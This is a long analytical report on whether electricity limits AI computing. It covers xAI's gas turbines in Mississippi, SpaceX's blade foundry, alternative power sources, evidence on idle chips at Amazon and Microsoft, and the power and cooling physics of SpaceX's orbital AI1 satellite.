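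Multiplying 110,000 chips by 1.4 kilowatts gives 154 megawatts, about half of what Musk says is necessary, so he is right that this simple estimate is far too low. But his figure is for the generating capacity to install. Average consumption would be a good deal lower, since the hottest hour is rare and the spare generators usually sit idle. Some of that capacity is also needed only because a data centre off the grid has to buy all of its own spares instead of sharing spare power plants with other customers.

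GE Vernova's 20 GW of turbines a year could power about 7 million GB300s, at 2.7 kilowatts per chip, if every turbine went to AI. But data centre operators make up only about a fifth of its gas customers, though some of its utility customers are also buying turbines to serve data centres.

### How did xAI power Colossus 2?

xAI began installing turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, a few miles from its Memphis data centre, on 1 August 2025, according to the lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. By February 2026 it had 27 of them with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). The NAACP is a civil rights organization, and it objects to the pollution near Black neighbourhoods. Half a gigawatt in about six months is extremely fast,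 considering that a new power plant typically waits more than four years just to join the grid.

xAI saved time by not getting air permits for these turbines first. Mississippi's environmental regulator said they were exempt because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP argued that a state can't grant exemptions from the federal Clean Air Act. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency updated its turbine rules, with language that environmental groups read as confirming that temporary turbines need permits, the Memphis Flyer reports.

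xAI kept adding turbines during the dispute. It had 46 by May, when the regulator said the company didn't even have to notify it of new ones, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. By the end of July it had 69 without permits, as Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*, reports. If the later ones were about as big as the first 27, they came to roughly 1.3 GW, enough for more than 450,000 GB300s by Musk's estimate.

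The company is replacing them with a permanent plant. In March the state approved 41 turbines totalling 1.2 GW, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The permit requires pollution controls and computer modelling of the emissions, and regulators said these would keep the plant within air quality limits, as Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* reports. xAI will finish the plant in early 2027, according to court documents cited by DeSoto County News. The turbines average 29 MW each, while the largest models produce several hundred, so xAI has partly avoided the queue for large turbines by buying small ones.

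Residents have complained about noise and worry about their health. Opponents allege that each year the site emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The state's governor, Tate Reeves, supports the project. He wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising.

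The courts have so far been more sympathetic to the NAACP than the state has. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the administration's request in October. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown also refused the company's request on 30 October. She wrote that the regulator had misread the law, because the exemption was for mobile generators and these turbines clearly didn't qualify. (The fines in that headline are for starting construction without stormwater permits.) The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide it. The regulator replied that it isn't a party to the case and that the order doesn't bind it.

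The permanent plant looks safer because the state's permit board upheld its approval of the 41 turbines after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

Musk used Colossus 2 as evidence that building your own power plant is too hard to be a general solution. It also shows that a determined company can build about a gigawatt of generating capacity from nothing in a year. xAI has committed to developing 1.2 GW of its own power for every additional data centre, E&E News reports. Other companies may find it harder to build that fast, because xAI's speed depended on a friendly regulator and a legal theory that a federal judge has now rejected.

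### Can SpaceX make its own blades?

Musk said in February that SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to cast turbine blades themselves. On 30 August, The Information reported that SpaceX was preparing a foundry in Bastrop, Texas (Vaughan, *SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch*). Musk then confirmed the plan and said it would bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner (Kachru 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX To Build Foundry For Gas Turbine Blades*).

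SpaceX bought about 830 acres in the area between March and June, and two new buildings had appeared beside its Starlink factory by July, according to Dong. The company was also hiring engineers for a blade and vane production line. But an analyst who searched the state's environmental and building records found no permits or construction filings for a foundry.

The 18 months match Musk's earlier statement that buyers can get every other part 12 to 18 months before the blades. The foundry could not save more time than that, because the other parts would then delay delivery. SpaceX would still need a turbine maker to accept its blades and assemble the machines.

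Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks SpaceX in particular has a good reason to try making turbine blades. The pumps in its Raptor rocket engines need castings made from the same alloys, in the same furnaces, by the same skilled workers, so the two businesses could share the cost. However, a rocket engine runs for minutes at a time and a power plant runs for years, so SpaceX's experience with rockets doesn't prove it can make blades that last in a power plant. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, believes Musk can do it. Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, said that people who believe this don't know how to build infrastructure.

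Musk is buying generating capacity rather than waiting for the foundry. He has bought APR Energy, which owns about a gigawatt of mobile turbines, and SpaceX may also be buying from FTAI Aviation, which converts used aircraft engines into generators. Morgan Stanley estimates that he could obtain 3 to 4 GW through such deals by the end of 2027, well before the earliest date in his 36-month claim. That would run 1.1 to 1.5 million GB300s.

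### Are engines, fuel cells or reactors faster?

Gas engines are the closest substitute for turbines. They use pistons, like ship engines, so they don't need a turbine's special blades. Most produce 2 to 20 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site would need at least 50 and often several hundred. That means more maintenance, but the site needs less backup capacity because an engineer can stop one engine without losing much power. Developers can usually get engines sooner than a large turbine, though AI companies have been ordering them by the gigawatt and waits have grown.

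Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it, so they emit very little of the pollution that people in Southaven complain about. They are built in factories as self-contained boxes and can be installed within months. They usually cost more per kilowatt than turbines, and their cells wear out after several years. Production is also limited. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier to data centres, was aiming for a factory capacity of 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, a tenth of GE Vernova's.

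Nuclear power cannot expand fast enough to matter by Musk's dates. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about a decade to build, and together they cost more than $30 billion for 2.2 GW. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but only a few can be restarted.

Turbines, engines and most fuel cells also run on natural gas, which adds to global warming. Dong reports a BloombergNEF estimate that US carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 20% if developers built all the off-grid gas plants they have planned for data centres. A 20% rise in total US emissions would take about 270 GW of gas plants running nonstop, so the estimate may refer only to emissions from generating electricity.

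### Could solar panels and batteries do it?

Dwarkesh Patel was right that the solar panels needed to supply a steady terawatt would cover about 1% of US land. A large solar farm needs roughly 5.5 acres per megawatt, so the 4.1 TW of panels required would take up about 23 million acres, about a third of Nevada's area.

At the pace US developers planned for 2026, building that much would take more than 90 years, so Musk's scepticism about a terawatt on the ground is fair for the next decade. But nobody needs a terawatt yet, and Collison was asking about the next few data centres.

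A one-gigawatt data centre would need 4.1 GW of solar panels on about 35 square miles, plus batteries to run it overnight. Sixteen hours of storage would take 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At rough US prices of $1.10 per watt for the solar farm and $200 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, the total is about $8 billion. That is much more than a gas plant costs to build, though solar has no fuel costs. It is also much less than the cost of the data centre itself, which is roughly $40 billion or more including chips.

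Batteries sized for one night won't last through a cloudy week in December, so the data centre would also need gas engines or a grid connection, or its operator would have to switch off some chips. Backup engines would burn little fuel over a year, but the developer would still have to buy them.

Musk's first objection was permits. This objection is a good one for Nevada, where the federal government owns about 80% of the land, but weaker for Texas, where nearly all land is private. When Collison brought up private land, Musk instead talked about how fast factories can make solar cells.

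His second objection, tariffs, is also partly right. In 2025 the United States set duties on solar cells and panels from four Southeast Asian countries, ranging from tens of percent to more than 3,500% depending on the maker. Musk said Colossus would be much easier to power with solar without the tariffs. But he put the price of Chinese solar cells at 25 to 30 cents a watt, which is probably too high, and even at that price a 300% tariff would add only about $3.4 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt site, less than a tenth of the total.

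Musk also said it was "very difficult to scale other forms of power" besides gas, except possibly solar. Despite tariffs, other developers planned enough solar for 2026 to produce almost three times as much electricity as the new gas plants.

According to Dong, Musk was saying by August that gas would be needed for some years to supplement solar, and that SpaceX and Tesla were each building factories to make 100 GW of solar panels a year. On the ground, 100 GW of panels would supply about 24 GW on average, roughly what Patel estimates all the world's AI computing used in February. If the factories open on schedule, around January 2029, they will end the shortage of American solar panels, one of Musk's main reasons for moving AI to orbit.

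## Did AI chips pile up without power by the end of 2026?

Some did. Amazon has been storing Nvidia racks in warehouses since the summer, partly because some of its data centres don't have enough electricity to run them. But the documented stock is a small part of a year's production, and buyers were still competing for chips in the autumn. Musk was right that companies would have "real trouble" switching their chips on, but his stronger claim that chips would be "piling up" by the end of 2026 looks like an exaggeration so far.

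### What would make the claim true?

Read literally, Musk's claim that chip output will exceed "the ability to turn chips on" is true almost every month, because chips take weeks or months to get from the factory to a working data centre. If output grows by 50% a year and installation takes two months, manufacturers will always be making about 7% more chips than their customers are switching on, even with unlimited electricity, because the chips being switched on were made two months earlier, when output was lower.

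The delay also means some chips are always idle. If installation takes one month, about a twelfth of a year's output is waiting at any time, or a sixth if it takes two. So the claim is only interesting if companies have many more idle chips than this, and for lack of electricity. A reasonable test is whether chips that lack only power add up to at least two months of production.

The cause of idle chips is hard to establish, because a site can lack several things at once. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained in 2025 of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. Nadella said he was short of "warm shells", which are finished buildings with power and cooling ready. That could mean he lacked electricity, builders, or both. He said this before Musk made his forecast, so a few idle chips at the end of 2026 wouldn't show that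 anything had changed.

### What happened at Amazon?

The best evidence for Musk comes from internal Amazon emails that Business Insider obtained and reported on in October. In August, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, expected to receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks before they could go to their final sites. One email projected another $3 billion worth a month "for the foreseeable future". In *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, Sunil (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Business Insider some AWS sites had room for more racks but not enough power to turn them on. At least one AWS team had no clear forecast of when it could install the arriving racks.

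This evidence doesn't fully support Sunil's headline. The $5 billion is what Amazon expected to receive early in one month, and nobody has reported how much of it went into storage, how long it stayed there, or how much was waiting for electricity.

Amazon had also changed how it buys racks. It used to take ownership of them once they were finished and delivered to a data centre, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). (GPUs are the chips that run most AI.) Under the new process, Early Rack Receipt, Amazon takes and pays for them earlier. Some racks that would once have waited at a supplier now wait in Amazon's warehouses, so its stock would have risen even if every site had plenty of power.

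According to SecurityDog (2026), in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*, a spokesperson called storing finished racks near their sites "best business practice" and denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a plan for installing them. This is a fair defence of keeping some stock, but it doesn't contradict the report, because the spokesperson also said that the racks wait there until power is ready, according to Long Yue in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*.

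Some stock of unused chips is normal because buildings take much longer to prepare than servers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that Amazon has to invest in a building two years ahead but buys servers and network equipment only a few months ahead, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). He said Amazon wouldn't buy the servers if customers didn't appear. But a delay after it has ordered them will leave racks in a warehouse. Analysts at Bernstein said that permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and hardware run on different schedules and rarely finish together.

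However, Amazon has a strong financial reason not to buy racks that it can't use for years. Its free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell to minus $7.6 billion in the year to June. At a staff meeting in September, the AWS finance chief jokingly congratulated Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's infrastructure, on turning the cash flow negative.

Amazon took the racks early because it feared that scarce hardware would otherwise go to someone else. This is some evidence against Musk's claim, because a buyer has little need to hoard chips when the whole industry has more than it can plug in. But hoarding can outlast a real shortage. If every company buys early because it expects its rivals to, the industry can end up with too many chips while each company still thinks it has too few.

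Amazon has problems besides electricity. Kalyanaraman told staff that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon was paying to house workers for the two or three years of a project. Uko (2026), in *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*, reports that the head of AWS also complained of 100 proposed bans on data centres. AWS has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks power that Amazon has obtained but could lose. Some grid agreements let a utility take back a customer's allocation if construction falls behind, so a shortage of electricians can lead to a loss of power.

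### Are other companies storing chips too?

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks an enormous number of AI chips have piled up. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026), he argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by customers who take years to install the chips.

Zitron's main example is Microsoft. A source familiar with its systems gave him and The Guardian data showing about 2.2 million AI chips in operation that cost about $50 billion and used about 2 GW of power. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of data centre capacity was for AI chips. Zitron concludes that Microsoft has misled investors about its AI capacity and that most GPUs are in storage.

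The 2 GW figure is well supported, but it doesn't measure how many chips Microsoft has bought but not installed. Microsoft explains the other 10 GW by saying that AI tools also need a lot of ordinary processors. The Guardian asked whether a shortage of chips was holding Microsoft back, which is close to the opposite of Zitron's theory.

Microsoft's spending gives Zitron's argument some support. The company invested $45.2 billion between July and September, about three quarters of it in short-lived equipment, mainly processors and GPUs, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (Lu, 2026). That three quarters comes to about $34 billion, while all the GPUs Microsoft had running in the summer cost $50 billion. If half of the $34 billion went on GPUs, Microsoft would have to switch on roughly 0.7 GW more of them every quarter to avoid stockpiling them. This is possible, since it opened 24 data centres in that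 quarter. If its AI capacity is still near 2 GW next spring, Zitron's argument will look much more convincing.

Zitron also wrote that at Stargate Abilene, a huge data centre site in Texas, two buildings were running at about 103 megawatts each, and a third was complete but had almost no equipment inside. Fortune (2025) reported that finished data centres in Santa Clara, Nvidia's home town, stood empty in 2025 while they waited for grid power. An empty building can therefore be a sign of a power shortage even when no chips are idle, if its owner held off ordering them.

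Oracle may face a worse problem than Amazon's. Li Jia writes in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* that Oracle's 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, or the spring of 2029 if things go badly, because regulators reopened their review of the transmission lines. But with two years' notice, Oracle has time to send the chips elsewhere.

The value of AI companies' assets that aren't yet in service is weak evidence that chips piled up without power, because these assets normally include half-finished buildings and power equipment as well as servers. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, Bu Shuqing's summary of a column by Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, reports that the companies hold almost $350 billion of them. At the $25 billion per gigawatt that Microsoft's GPUs cost, that much money would buy 14 GW of chips, more than half of Patel's estimate for all the world's AI computing in February. But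 a company that pays for its buildings two years ahead will always have a lot of assets that aren't yet in service.

Nvidia also warned investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could limit its results. Companies list almost every risk in such warnings, so this one is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee of OpenAI's rent, which it provided to help the developer SB Energy build data centres, is better evidence. Nvidia would hardly take on such a large risk if it thought its customers could easily find places for its chips.

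### How big is Morgan Stanley's power gap?

Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley come closest to endorsing Musk's claim. They wrote that "there isn't enough power to do what everyone wants to do" and that manufacturers were building more semiconductors "than there are places to put them". Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, noted the similarity to Musk's warning.

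Morgan Stanley reached its estimate roughly as follows:

1. It forecast how many AI chips manufacturers would sell for use in the United States from 2026 to 2028, and how much power they would need. The published figures imply about 94 GW.
2. It subtracted the power that data centres could get from the grid.
3. It subtracted power from other sources, including about 19 GW from on-site turbines and engines and 6 GW from Bloom Energy's fuel cells, with smaller amounts from nuclear plants and converted cryptocurrency mines.
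4. This left a gap of 32 GW, or 34% of what the chips would need.

EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports that the U.S. data center power gap is projected to grow to about 72 GW by 2029. The Chinese finance site JRJ's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 77 GW, out of 160 GW of new demand between 2026 and 2029.

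These figures don't show that 34% of chips are idle now. They cover three years, and most of the gap could come at the end of that period. They also compare a forecast of chip sales with a forecast of power, and companies will adjust if the two don't match, whether by ordering fewer chips, building abroad or finding more electricity. Morgan Stanley has already cut its forecast of the American share of the world's AI computing from 60% to 55%.

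The gap also depends heavily on how many chips companies buy. Moody's figure of 45 GW through 2030 is less than half of what Morgan Stanley expects the chips to need by 2028. If demand matches Moody's figure, there may be no national gap.

Morgan Stanley's other forecasts suggest it doesn't expect a crisis this winter. It expects no material effect on Nvidia's or Broadcom's 2027 results, partly because both companies had already allowed for limits on land, power and buildings. It worries more about makers of memory, optical parts and power components, whose customers could use up their stocks and then cut orders. In November it estimated that about 5 GW of US data centres would slip from 2028 to 2029, but said the big cloud companies were largely keeping their spending plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). If customers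 had large stocks of chips they couldn't use, they would probably be cutting their orders for next year.

### Are chips still scarce?

Chips were still hard to buy in April, which suggests that power had not replaced them as the main limit. Goldman (2026) reported in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* that the shortage extended to Nvidia's own researchers. Memory, which every AI chip needs, is also scarce. Lip-Bu Tan, the head of Intel, said in February that there would be "no relief until 2028", and higher memory prices added to Microsoft's equipment bill in the autumn. A memory shortage limits how many AI chips manufacturers can finish, which makes a pile of them less likely.

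Prices for rented chips are also high. In mid-October an hour on a B200, an Nvidia chip slightly older than the GB300, cost $6.01. That was about 40% above January's low and close to the record set in March, according to Long Yue. High rents fit Musk's claim as well as the opposite view, though people sometimes cite them as evidence against him. A power shortage would leave some GPUs idle and raise the rent for those that are running. High rents do rule out a lack of demand as an explanation for idle chips.

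The rents for old chips are more informative. New chips do far more computing per watt, so if electricity were the only limit, owners should replace old chips with new ones, an option BloombergNEF has also pointed out. Yet a Goldman Sachs trader wrote in October that even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still rents for a good price. Owners most likely keep such old chips running because they can't get enough new ones. But the new racks are also heavy and need liquid cooling, so many old buildings couldn't take them without a major refit.

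Executives tend to name several limits at once. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, said in February that his biggest worry was capacity, and listed "power, land, supply chain constraints". Jassy said in October that Amazon had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and much of it for 2028. In 2023 Kalyanaraman had promised him that AWS's shortage would end before 2027. The heads of Nvidia and Broadcom both say that power is now harder to arrange than chips or memory. They know their customers' plans well, but as chip suppliers they have an interest in blaming delays on something other than chips.

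Companies still switched on a lot of computing in 2026. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was 48% higher between July and September than a year before (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). SpaceX's AI division had 1.7 GW running on 30 September, nearly as much as Bloomberg's figure for Microsoft's AI chips. This supports Musk's prediction that his company would be better than its rivals at switching chips on. Bryant reports that SpaceX is renting out some of this capacity at "astronomical" rates.

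Bryant also cites the research firm Currence, which found that builders had not broken ground on half of the large data centre projects announced for 2026. SemiAnalysis rejects similar claims that half of this year's data centres are late, saying they come from forecasters who treat every press release as a real project. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, but its objection is reasonable because many developers request grid connections they never use. Projects that were never serious also have no chips waiting for them.

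### How many chips are idle?

The table makes a rough estimate from the reported dollar figures, assuming that a rack costs $3.5 million and holds 72 chips. Microsoft's $50 billion of GPUs for 2 GW works out at $25 million per megawatt. A GB300 rack uses about 135 kilowatts, so it would cost about $3.4 million at that rate. Many of Microsoft's chips are older models, but industry estimates for a new rack are also usually between $3 million and $4 million.

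| Amazon's GB300 racks | Value | Racks | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in August | $5 billion | 1,400 | 100,000 | 190 MW |
| Two months of later deliveries | $6 billion | 1,700 | 120,000 | 230 MW |
| All deliveries, August to December | $17 billion | 4,900 | 350,000 | 660 MW |

The last row shows the most Amazon could have in storage under this process if it received everything it expected and installed none of it. It would then have about 350,000 idle chips, which would need roughly a gigawatt of generating equipment by Musk's estimate. That would be a serious problem for Amazon, whose earlier Nvidia order was for just over a million GPUs, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*.

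It would still be small relative to the industry. Nvidia sold about $51 billion of data centre hardware in the three months to October 2025, or about $205 billion a year, and its sales have grown since. Even the full $17 billion is 8% of that annual figure. The 660 megawatts is about 3% of the 21 gigawatts of data centres that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2026.

The middle row, which assumes that racks wait two months on average, is more likely for Amazon. If half of those racks are waiting for electricity, and the whole industry has five times as many waiting for it, that would be $15 billion of chips, or about 7% of a year's sales at the 2025 rate. The total would have to be at least $34 billion to meet the test of two months' production.

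The weakest part of this estimate is the multiplication by five, because no other company's emails have leaked. Five is probably too high, since Amazon spends more than any of its rivals, but it could be far too low if Zitron is right about Microsoft.

### Was Musk right?

Musk deserves credit for the milder version of his claim. By October the largest cloud company was storing racks it couldn't plug in, and Morgan Stanley was warning about the same problem. Many people in the industry already expected this, as Nadella's complaint shows, but Musk gave a date that was about right.

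The stronger version is probably false. Chips that sit unused only for lack of electricity seem to make up well under a tenth of a year's production, and manufacturers can still sell everything they make. There is perhaps a one in five chance that company accounts for the end of 2026 will show a much larger stock. Musk expected electricity to replace chips as the main limit by about now, but companies are short of both, as well as memory and electricians.

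## Can a satellite power, cool and protect AI chips?

A satellite can probably power, cool and protect AI chips, as long as it works mostly on its own. SpaceX's first design, AI1, needs no new physics. Its solar panels are ordinary, and its radiator is large enough if the chips run fairly hot. Musk was also about right that a solar panel produces five times as much power in orbit as on the ground. Repairs and data links are bigger problems, because nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit, and today's lasers are too slow to join thousands of satellites into one machine for training a large model. No one has yet run AI chips in orbit at close to AI1's 120 kilowatts.

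### What is AI1 made of?

SpaceX presented its AI1 satellite in a video in June 2026, the week the company listed on the stock market. In a transcript, *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), Musk calls it "a rack of compute in space". He meant a full rack of Nvidia GB300s, which he said usually draws around 120 kilowatts. SpaceX could also fit Nvidia's newer Rubin chips or TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

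Most of the satellite is panels. SpaceX assumes that each square metre of solar array produces 250 watts, so 150 kilowatts requires 600 square metres, a bit more than two tennis courts. The radiator covers up to 110 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. Pumps push liquid through the radiator in loops. It has spare loops in case one fails, and shielding against micrometeoroids (fast-moving grains of rock and dust).

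SpaceX lists 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1 but doesn't give its mass. The satellite would weigh about 2.1 tons if that figure refers to peak power, or about 1.7 tons if it refers to average power. Either is very light, since a 72-chip Nvidia rack on the ground weighs about 1.4 tons by itself. SpaceX will therefore have to remove most of the rack's metal and rebuild the rest, rather than simply attach a standard rack to solar panels.

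SpaceX's existing satellites suggest how hard this is. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kilograms and has panels that produce 28 kilowatts, or 49 kilowatts per ton, according to estimates in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for AI computing in orbit. AI1 would have to produce about 40% more power per ton than the Starlink, and the 100 kilowatts per ton that Musk assumed on the podcast would be about double the Starlink's figure. An AI satellite doesn't need a Starlink's big antennas, which Musk says makes it simpler, but it does need a rack of chips and a much bigger radiator.

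The power budget is tight too. Quartz (2026) reports that the panels are rated at 150 kilowatts in total, the same as the chips' peak, which leaves nothing for pumps, lasers and thrusters at that load. A battery could cover short peaks. The chips average 120 kilowatts, which leaves 30 to spare, but the satellite will need some of that later because radiation slowly damages solar cells. If the panels lose 2% a year, they'll produce about 136 kilowatts after five years.

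### Does a solar panel produce five times as much in orbit?

The first section checked Musk's "five times" using his own figure for the energy lost in the atmosphere, but measurements of sunlight give almost the same answer. Sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere and about 1,000 at the ground on a clear day with the sun high. Manufacturers rate panels at 1,000 watts per square metre, so a one-kilowatt panel would produce about 1.36 kilowatts in orbit. That is about 5.4 times the 0.25 kilowatts it would average on the ground at Patel's capacity factor of 25%.

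The answer depends a lot on which panels and orbits you compare. The table accounts for Earth's shadow, which blocks about 4% of the sunlight in SpaceX's preferred orbit and about 35% in a low orbit near the equator.

| Panel on the ground | Capacity factor | Gain in a dawn-dusk orbit | Gain in a low orbit near the equator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, turning to follow the sun | 33% | 4.0 times | 2.7 times |
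| Patel's figure | 25% | 5.2 times | 3.5 times |
| Fixed panel, middle latitudes | 17% | 7.7 times | 5.2 times |
| Cloudy northern Europe | 11% | 12 times | 8 times |

This explains why published estimates differ. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give "up to 8×" for a panel at middle latitudes. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives three to five times for a good site. Musk's five is in between and fits the sunny places where American developers build.

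It may even be a little low. US solar farms usually install about 30% more panel capacity than their grid equipment can handle, and official capacity factors measure output against the equipment's limit. The panels' own capacity factor is therefore closer to 19%, which would make the gain about sevenfold.

AI1's design could use silicon solar cells. Its 250 watts per square metre is 18% of the sunlight, which silicon can manage even with gaps between the cells. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) assumes 400 watts per square metre, which would take far more expensive cells.

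However, a panel on the ground lasts 25 to 30 years, while satellites in low orbit are usually designed for about five. Five years at five times the output equals 25 years of output on the ground, so a panel produces roughly the same amount of electricity over its life in either place. In orbit it does so much sooner and without a big battery. That's valuable to a company in a hurry, and it suits AI chips, which are also out of date after five years or so. But a fleet in orbit will keep needing new panels, while a solar farm built this year will still be running in 2050.

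### Which orbits avoid the Earth's shadow?

The best low orbit is the dawn-dusk orbit, a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night. A satellite there needs no fuel to stay lined up with the sun. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge turns a near-polar orbit by about one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth moves around the sun.

Even there it isn't quite "always sunny". The Earth's axis is tilted, so for about three months a year a satellite at 600 kilometres passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit, for up to about 20 minutes. Over a year this blocks about 4% of the sunlight. AI1 could carry a battery of about 40 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of a small electric car's, or switch off its chips while it is in shadow.

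SpaceX's planned orbits are too low for Musk's idea of flying high enough to leave Earth's shadow, though the idea is sound in principle. SpaceX's November licence covers orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometres. At either end of that range, a satellite in a lower-tilt orbit, such as the 30-degree ones SpaceX applied for, typically spends about 35 minutes of each lap in shadow. A lap takes about 95 minutes at the bottom and 105 at the top, so climbing gains very little. A satellite at 36,000 kilometres would be in shadow only about 1% of the time, but getting there takes much more fuel, and the radiation is worse.

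Running AI1 through 35 minutes of darkness would take 70 kilowatt-hours. The battery would have to supply this about 15 times a day, or 27,000 times in five years, and lithium batteries last that many cycles only if each discharge uses a small part of their capacity, perhaps 30%. The satellite would need about 230 kilowatt-hours of batteries, which would weigh more than a ton, on a satellite that weighs about two tons. Its solar array would have to be at least 50% larger to charge them.

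SpaceX would probably do better to pause the chips while a satellite is in Earth's shadow, even though each satellite would then do a third less computing. Or it could use only dawn-dusk orbits, where Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think there is room for terawatts of computing. Musk's claim that satellites in orbit need no batteries is nearly true there, but it is wrong for the other orbits in SpaceX's application unless the chips pause in shadow.

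### Can AI1 get rid of its heat?

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Removing that heat is not easy in space, even though space is cold, because a vacuum is a good insulator. A thermos flask has a vacuum in its walls for the same reason.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat a radiator can shed:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power radiated in watts, A is the surface area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero (water freezes at 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and is about 0.9 for a good coating. Temperature matters most because it is raised to the fourth power, so a slightly hotter surface radiates a lot more heat.

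AI1's radiator temperature depends on whether the 110 square metres counts one side of the panels or both.

| What the 110 m² counts | Radiating surface | At 150 kW | At 120 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side | 220 m² | 340 K (67°C) | 322 K (48°C) |
| Both sides | 110 m² | 404 K (131°C) | 382 K (109°C) |

The 110 square metres almost certainly counts only one side of the radiator. In the video, SpaceX gave a design figure of 1,400 watts per square metre for radiators that work on both sides. At that rate, 110 square metres would shed 154 kilowatts, just above the peak. If the 110 square metres counted both sides, the radiator would have to be hotter than boiling water even on an average day, and liquid that hot can't cool today's chips.

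These temperatures leave out heat from outside the satellite. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans to keep the radiator "knife edge to the sun". It should therefore absorb little sunlight, but it will still absorb infrared light from the Earth. At an altitude of 600 kilometres, this would add very roughly 12 to 20 kilowatts and raise the radiator's temperature by about 10 degrees, to around 77°C at peak power and 58°C at average power.

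AI1's chips would run hotter than they would on the ground, where Nvidia designs its liquid-cooled racks for water that enters at up to about 45°C. Musk has written that GPUs are designed to work at 370 kelvin, or 97°C. At peak power, that would leave a tight margin of 20 degrees to move the heat from the chip into the liquid, along the pipes and out across the panel. At average power, the margin would be almost 40 degrees, which is much more comfortable and may be one reason SpaceX plans for 120 kilowatts most of the time.

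The International Space Station sheds about 70 kilowatts of heat through 422 square metres of radiator, Tom's Hardware reports, or 166 watts per square metre. AI1 has to shed more than eight times as much per square metre. The station's figure is lower partly because its radiators also cool the crew's cabins and so run near the freezing point of water. A surface at 340 kelvin radiates 2.3 times as much as one at 275. The remaining factor of about 3.5 has to come from elsewhere, for example from always staying edge-on to the sun and carrying less spare capacity.

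Weight is probably the harder part. Forethought estimates that the station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. At that rate, AI1's radiators would weigh over 11 tons, five times as much as the whole satellite. Forethought thinks modern carbon-fibre panels could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 400 and 900 kilograms. Engineers have shown the materials work in prototype panels, but no one has flown radiators this good at the size a data centre would need.

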